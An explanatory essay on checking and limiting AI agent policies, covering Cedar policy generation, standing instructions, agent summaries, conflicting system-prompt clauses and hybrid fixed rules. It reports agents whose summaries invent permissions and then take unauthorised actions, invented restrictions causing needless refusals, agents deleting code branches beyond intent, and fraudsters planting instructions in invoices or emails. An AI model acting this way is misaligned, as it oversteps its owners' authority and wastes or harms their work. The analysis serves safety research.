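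Checks of syntax, consistency and meaning can't determine whether a policy is too strict for the work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had Gemini 3 Pro turn an 88-rule policy on medical records into Cedar. Ordinary code checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and another model judged whether the meaning matched the original policy. The researchers added some rules from existing software and replayed recorded runs of an agent doing ordinary tasks. The agent tried to change a record in 259 of these runs, and the policy blocked 253 of them.

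Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than earlier hand-written ones, which covered only 23 of the 88. They may be right, but they measured how much the policy blocked, not whether an agent could still do its job under it. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. If the recorded tasks gave the agent no chance to ask anyone, no agent could have complied, and the rules would have had much the same effect as the shop's deadlock.

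Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, deal with excessive strictness by setting a limit on each side. A ceiling contains everything that the policy may allow, and a floor contains everything it must allow. If *F* is the set of requests in the floor, *C* the set in the ceiling, and *P* the set that the finished policy permits, then the solver checks that

*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*

A policy that denies everything fails as soon as the floor contains one request.

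In their example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download an embargoed track. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves a short condition for each sentence, and the program combines these conditions into floors and ceilings before any model writes the policy. If the policy omits the embargo, the solver returns a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the model then has to tighten the policy.

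The reviewer also has to approve the policy's vocabulary. If the system only labels some users "band member", a member of any band can download this album. No later check can detect the mistake, because they all use the same label. The system needs to record which band made the album and who belongs to that band.

In a test with 200 written requirements, *AutoCedar* used GPT-6 Luna to write policies, and 178 of them permitted exactly the right requests. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the policies directly, 132 did. *AutoCedar* returned 197 policies, and the 19 incorrect ones still satisfied every floor and ceiling because those limits did not express what the requirements meant.

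### Rules that GPT-5 wrote without correction

All of these systems make the model write its rules in a restricted language, but *AIR*, from February 2026, leaves more of each rule in plain English. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a remedy. For example, one rule is triggered when an agent runs a Python program. It checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, has the copy deleted and any others looked for. The check comes after the action, so the rule limits damage that has already begun. The system can then write another rule to block similar plans.

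In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote the rules from a description of the agent, three examples by developers and some sample tasks. Nobody corrected them. The table compares the share of harmful incidents that these rules detected with the share that the developers' own rules detected in separate runs:

| Agent | Incidents with GPT-5's rules | Detected | Detected with developers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
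| Writes and runs programs | 557 | 85% | 96% |
| Operates a simulated household robot | 149 | 96% | 100% |
| Uses a web browser | 44 | 89% | 94% |

GPT-5's rules came fairly close to the developers' rules, and newer models would probably do better. The gap was wider for remedies. After detecting an incident, the browser agent fixed the problem in 85% of cases with GPT-5's rules and 98% with the developers'. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a file that the agent had permanently deleted.

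These figures probably overstate how well the generated rules work, because GPT-5 had seen sample tasks from the same collections that supplied the test. The count of false alarms comes from the developers' rules, which raised none in 85 harmless tasks, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5's rules would interrupt ordinary work.

The household robot example shows that a rule can be too narrow or too broad. One of GPT-5's checks looked for a metal fork in the microwave, so a metal spoon or a sheet of foil could pass. Another warned that a microwave may cause a fire, which applies whenever someone heats food in one. A reviewer would be more likely to notice such faults if the system showed her how the rule would handle a few borderline cases, such as foil, a ceramic plate and a potato.

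### What carries over from homes

Tests for conflicts between home rules work almost unchanged on agent policies. The gold customer's refund is the same kind of problem as a window that one rule opens and another closes. Cedar makes such conflicts easier to settle because a prohibition always overrides a permission, a default that homes lack. Refusing a tool call is usually safe, because the agent can try something else or hand the conversation to a person, but it can do harm when the call would have stopped a fraudulent payment or rebooked a stranded passenger.

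Fixed requirements also carry over to agents, though somebody still has to write them down. Comparing versions may be even more useful for agents than for homes, because companies edit policies often and a small edit can affect thousands of customers. Trials also work better for agents, because a busy one may have 3,000 conversations in a few days, enough for a 95% chance of meeting a situation that arises once in a thousand conversations.

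Other methods are much less effective on agent policies. A model checker can examine a home because the home has a known list of devices, each with a few states. An agent's tool list gives each tool's name and fields but not everything the tool can do. A policy might forbid the tool that deletes files but permit one that runs programs, even though a program can delete files. As with the vacuum cleaner that set off the motion sensor, this connection appears nowhere in the rules. It is also harder to add by hand, because a general tool can affect almost anything.

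Cedar also can't enforce the order of actions by itself, because it evaluates each request separately, without storing earlier ones. To require an allergy check before a prescription, the surrounding software has to record the check and supply it to Cedar as a fact. AWS has since added a language called Dogwood for limits on how often or in what order an agent may act. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that drafts such rules from ordinary text.

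Text is even harder to check. A gate can compare a refund with a limit of $500, because the amount in the call is the amount the customer will receive, but it can't use arithmetic to decide whether an email promises a refund that the company doesn't owe. NOMOS's rules don't cover what the agent says. *AIR* can include a condition about the agent's text, but a model then has to interpret it each time, and no solver can prove that two such checks agree.

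The gate also gets some facts from a model. In ActGov, a model decides what role a recipient plays, where a piece of information came from, and whether the user's task requires checking a bank balance. One of the rules denies a balance check before a payment if the task doesn't need it. Suppose a user writes, "Pay the electricity bill if I can afford it." The agent must check the balance to follow this request. If the model labels the request an ordinary payment, the gate will refuse the lookup, as the verified rules require.

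Home sensors can also give wrong readings, but a household can test a leak sensor by wetting it. A model is harder to test because it may label one wording of a request correctly and another incorrectly. A company would need to test it on many phrasings of the same request, including the awkward ones that customers actually write, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

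## Standing instructions that a model interprets each time they run

Many people now give AI assistants standing instructions, which are lasting requests with no fixed rule for carrying them out, such as "Every Friday, pay the invoices that look routine." The product stores the words, and each Friday a model reads them again and decides what they mean.

If a standing instruction tells a model to pay invoices that "look routine" every Friday, a program can check the schedule in advance, but no formula defines which invoices look routine. Suppose the owner of a small firm wants the assistant never to pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed. A solver could search a formal rule for a payment that breaks this requirement. Under the standing instruction, the result depends on whether the model treats new bank details as routine, which may vary from week to week.

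A trial run also proves less about an instruction that a model interprets than about a fixed rule. A fixed rule that handles an invoice correctly today will handle an identical one the same way next year, but a model may not, because its output is partly random, because it is also reading different emails, or because the company has replaced it. Gizmochina's *7 things you can do with Gemini Spark* (2026) reports that Spark, Google's personal agent, ran on Gemini 3.5 in May. Google renamed it Tasks in October, according to Steele's *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (2026). By November it was moving to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). A different model may therefore be interpreting an instruction written in May, even though nobody has changed the wording.

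Even a very accurate model will probably make some mistakes over a year. If it judges 99.5% of invoices correctly and the firm receives ten a week, it will misjudge two or three of the year's 520 on average. If errors are independent, the chance of a year without a mistake is about 7%. A fixed rule may make more mistakes, but it makes them consistently, so an owner who finds one bad payment can find the others and correct the rule.

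### What the assistants store and what they ask again

The three companies' help pages describe similar arrangements. The table compares two Google pages, *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* and *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, with OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, which covers the company's agent for office work.

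| | Gemini Spark | ChatGPT | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A time, an email that passes a filter, or news on a topic | A time, or an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | A time, or the user |
| What the user writes or reviews | The schedule and the instructions | For tasks started by an event, the trigger, condition and prompt | The name, schedule and instructions |
| What may need approval during a run | Sending messages, changing data, buying things, submitting forms | Sending a message or changing outside data | Any connected tool that the user has set to "Always ask" |
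| What stops a recurring task | The user pauses or deletes it, turns Spark off, or cancels the subscription | The user pauses or deletes it, or ChatGPT pauses it for inactivity | The user pauses or deletes it |

ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks resemble trigger-action rules, with a prompt in place of the action. The trigger can be exact, such as a new email from a certain sender, but the model decides what to do about it. In Claude Cowork, the model can also write the instructions, which the user approves by clicking "Schedule".

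If an action needs approval, ChatGPT pauses the task until the user responds. Claude Cowork may wait for an answer or finish the task without the tool that needs approval. Either way, an invoice could go unpaid while the owner is on holiday. Google advises people not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive, and warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

In Claude Code's cloud tasks, the saved prompt tells the model what to do, but Anthropic says it "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run." This is sensible, since the owner wrote the prompt before anyone knew what the run would involve. However, a task can use all of the owner's connected services, including to change data, unless the owner removes them.

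The conditions under which a stored task runs can also change. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* stated that cloud tasks, then called routines, ran without approval prompts. By November, the documentation described cases in which runs pause for approval. Claude Cowork has also moved many users' tasks from their computers to the cloud, so a task that once needed the computer to be on can now run while the computer is asleep.

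Other details can stay fixed when they should change. When Google introduced an older feature called scheduled actions, 9to5Google reported that a location-based action would always use the place where the user created it. Someone who asked for a weekly list of local concerts and then moved to another town would keep getting listings for the old one.

Google lets users set a hard spending cap on purchases in advance, Newsroom America reports. The cap stays fixed while the model interprets the instruction, so it limits the loss from a bad decision but doesn't make the decision better. With a cap of $500 per run, a weekly task could still misspend $26,000 in a year.

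Few of these tasks have an expiry date. Claude Code deletes recurring tasks inside a session after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten task can run, but its cloud tasks can continue for longer. ChatGPT offers a "Never end" setting. If a user turns Spark off, its schedules pause, then resume automatically when the user turns it back on, perhaps months later. A task may also begin without the user requesting it. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update.

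A log may not show that an instruction has stopped working. Claude Code's history counts a run as successful if the session ended without a reported failure. Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to find out whether the model did the work.

### Permissions that nobody gave

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces most of its history with a summary and continues from that. The summary often states what the agent may do next, and usually no person reads it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often such summaries contained permissions or restrictions that contradicted the record.

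Chu wrote simulated tasks that involved customer records, reports and program code. Each task had a ledger that listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed somebody's approval. After developing the method on 24 task templates, Chu wrote 60 new ones for the test. At some point in each task the agent had to write a summary, and a fresh copy of the model, the successor, continued with only that summary and the system prompt, the operator's general instructions. A simple program flagged suspicious summaries, and two separate Claude Opus 5.5 reviewers checked them against the ledger. These are the summaries that both reviewers judged false in one full round on the 60 templates:

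| | Qwen3-8B, 1,044 summaries | gpt-oss-20b, 1,094 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a false restriction | 13 (1.2%) | 26 (2.4%) |
| Contained a false permission | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates are probably higher, because the reviewers saw only flagged summaries, and two people who checked a sample found more false statements than the reviewers had.

False permissions often came from a withdrawn approval, or from a casual remark by someone with no authority to approve anything. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. According to the summary, he had approved it once a maintenance window opened. Chu restored the task to that moment and ran the successor four times. It renamed the folder in two runs, but never did so when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler.

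Across 30 such replays, each run four times, successors took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary and 7 of 120 with the filler. With the full history instead of a summary, they took none. Chu pooled these results after seeing them, and all the improvement came from one model on four templates. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. There is fairly good evidence that a false permission can cause an unauthorised action, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

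The results for false restrictions were different. In the main planned test, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the false restriction and 119 of 148 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the earlier agents had asked to publish something in the wrong place, been refused, and concluded that all publishing needed approval. With that conclusion removed, successors still had no information about where they could publish. When Chu replaced it with the true permission, including the right place, successors asked in only 43 of 148 runs.

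Some false restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On the 60 test templates, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new sentence was true in these tasks because every requirement was written down. In an office with unwritten rules, it could stop an agent from asking for approval when it should.

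These were small models, and larger ones may make fewer such errors. But Chu also cites OpenAI's reports of similar problems during training, including a successor that followed restrictions its predecessor had invented. At gpt-oss-20b's rate, an agent that writes one summary a week would have about a 49% chance of recording at least one false permission in a year, if the summaries were independent. Chu studied summaries within a single task, but some standing tasks, such as ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, face a similar risk because they can use information from previous runs.

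Also giving the successor the correct permissions only partly solves the problem. When Chu planted a false approval in summaries, successors took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions to the end of the summary reduced this only to 42. A gate that checks the ledger before each action would be safer, because it would refuse the forbidden action whatever the summary contained.

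### Clauses that collide in one system prompt

An agent may also have to follow instructions that conflict from the start. *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) searched for such conflicts in six public system prompts, including ones for ChatGPT and the programming agent OpenHands. In one prompt, a clause told the agent to refactor inefficient code, which means to rewrite it without changing what it does, while another told it not to modify the code if a requested feature already existed. These clauses conflict when a user requests an existing feature in an inefficient program.

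The search worked in four steps:

1. A language model extracted 276 rules from the prompts and translated them into 560 formal clauses.
2. A solver looked for situations in which one clause required an action and another forbade it, much as it would for two rules in a home. It found 170 pairs of rules that might conflict.
3. The program wrote or adapted realistic requests to which both rules applied, 1,402 in all.
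4. Four models answered the requests, and another model judged which rules each answer obeyed.

The models obeyed both rules in 35% of 13,335 usable answers, only one rule in 42%, and neither in 23%. For some pairs, an answer could satisfy both rules because the original English contained an exception that the formal version omitted.

The outcome varied considerably between models given the same text. These are the results for the system prompt of Lovable, a service that builds websites and apps:

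| Rules obeyed | MiniMax-M2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 25% | 11% | 29% |
| Only the earlier one | 17% | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| Only the later one | 20% | 34% | 24% | 23% |
| Neither | 26% | 28% | 49% | 30% |

Replacing the model can change which of two conflicting instructions prevails. The policy language Cedar avoids this with a fixed order of precedence. A prompt can also state an order, but the model still has to apply it.

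Yan and colleagues deliberately created situations in which the rules applied at the same time, so the 35% does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also did not test each rule alone, so some of the violations may have happened even without a conflict. A person agreed with 84% of the judging model's labels. The four models tested are well behind current ones, and a newer model might obey both rules more often when that is possible. When it isn't, even a better model has to choose between them, and the prompt's author may never learn that it did.

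### What interpretation can handle

A fixed rule cannot use information that its author did not think to include. Suppose a rule pays any invoice within 10% of the supplier's usual amount. If a supplier writes to announce a 12% price rise, the rule will reject the next invoice, but a model that has read the letter could pay it. The heating rule that left a grandmother in the cold had no way to take account of her moving in, but a model with access to the family calendar might have. Later, better models may also interpret old instructions more sensibly.

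The same freedom lets a model do things the owner never wanted. In two of the internal incidents Anthropic has logged, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to models taking more initiative than the user intended.

Interpretation also gives outsiders a way to influence the decision. A fraudster can write on an invoice that it is routine and already approved by the owner. A rule that compares bank details ignores this text, but a model has to read it. Google warns that hidden instructions in an email or website can cause Spark to send private information elsewhere. Claude Code labels text that arrives with certain triggers as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt allows this.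 This helps, but the protection still depends on the model doing as it is told.

The risk of having a model interpret an instruction each time it runs depends on what a mistake would do. "Every morning, tell me what to prioritise" would be much less useful as a fixed rule, and a bad answer wastes only a minute of the reader's time. But a mistake in paying an invoice or unlocking a door may do harm before anybody reads the result.

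### Fixed rules with named exceptions

A middle course is to have a model translate the instruction into a fixed rule once, and to consult a model later only in exceptions that the rule names. The first half resembles Samsung's routine generator and the compiled policies for agents. For the invoices, the owner might approve this:

- IF it is Friday WHILE an unpaid invoice comes from an approved supplier with unchanged bank details, and is no more than 10% above the usual amount, THEN pay it.
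- If the invoice meets the same conditions but is between 10% and 30% above the usual amount, a model reads the recent correspondence and decides whether to pay it or ask the owner.
- In every other case, ask the owner.

A solver can check this arrangement without predicting the model's decision. Let *s* mean that the supplier is approved, *b* that the bank details are unchanged and *u* that the invoice is unpaid. Let *x* be the amount divided by the usual amount, and *m* mean that the model decides to pay. The system pays when

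*s* ∧ *b* ∧ *u* ∧ (*x* ≤ 1.1 ∨ (*x* ≤ 1.3 ∧ *m*))

Here ∨ means "or". The owner wants to be sure that every payment satisfies *s* ∧ *b* ∧ *u* ∧ *x* ≤ 1.3. The solver finds no exception whether *m* is true or false, so the guarantee holds even with a bad decision, a fraudulent note or a new model. TAPFixer takes the same approach to a person who might open a window at any moment.

The guarantee does not cover whether the model was right to pay an invoice 25% higher than usual. But if 5% of the firm's 520 invoices a year fall in the middle range, the model now judges only 26 of them. Even if it gets 5% of these harder cases wrong, it makes one or two mistakes a year, none of which can send money to a new bank account. When it judged every invoice, it made two or three mistakes a year.

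The translation can be wrong too. A person checked 80 of the rules that Yan and colleagues had translated into formal clauses and found that 94% were faithful to the original. A translation error would repeat at every run, but the owner could at least find it by reading the rule or looking at examples before approving it.

The exceptions also have to be narrow. If the owner adds "unless something looks odd", the model must look at every invoice again, and its decision can affect any of them. This is less dangerous if the model may only hold payments, not make them. It could then catch a fraudulent invoice for the usual amount, which the fixed rule would pay, and its worst mistake would be to delay a legitimate payment. For a rule that closes the water valve after a leak, acting is safer than waiting, so a model might be allowed to close the valve early but not to keep it open.

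Neither Chu nor Yan and colleagues tested such a combination, so it is unclear how many exceptions people would need or how well they would choose them. The firm would still need to retest the exceptions whenever it changed models. It could keep 50 past invoices with the correct decisions and run them through each new model. But if the new model misjudged one invoice in a hundred, this test would have only about a 39% chance of revealing an error.
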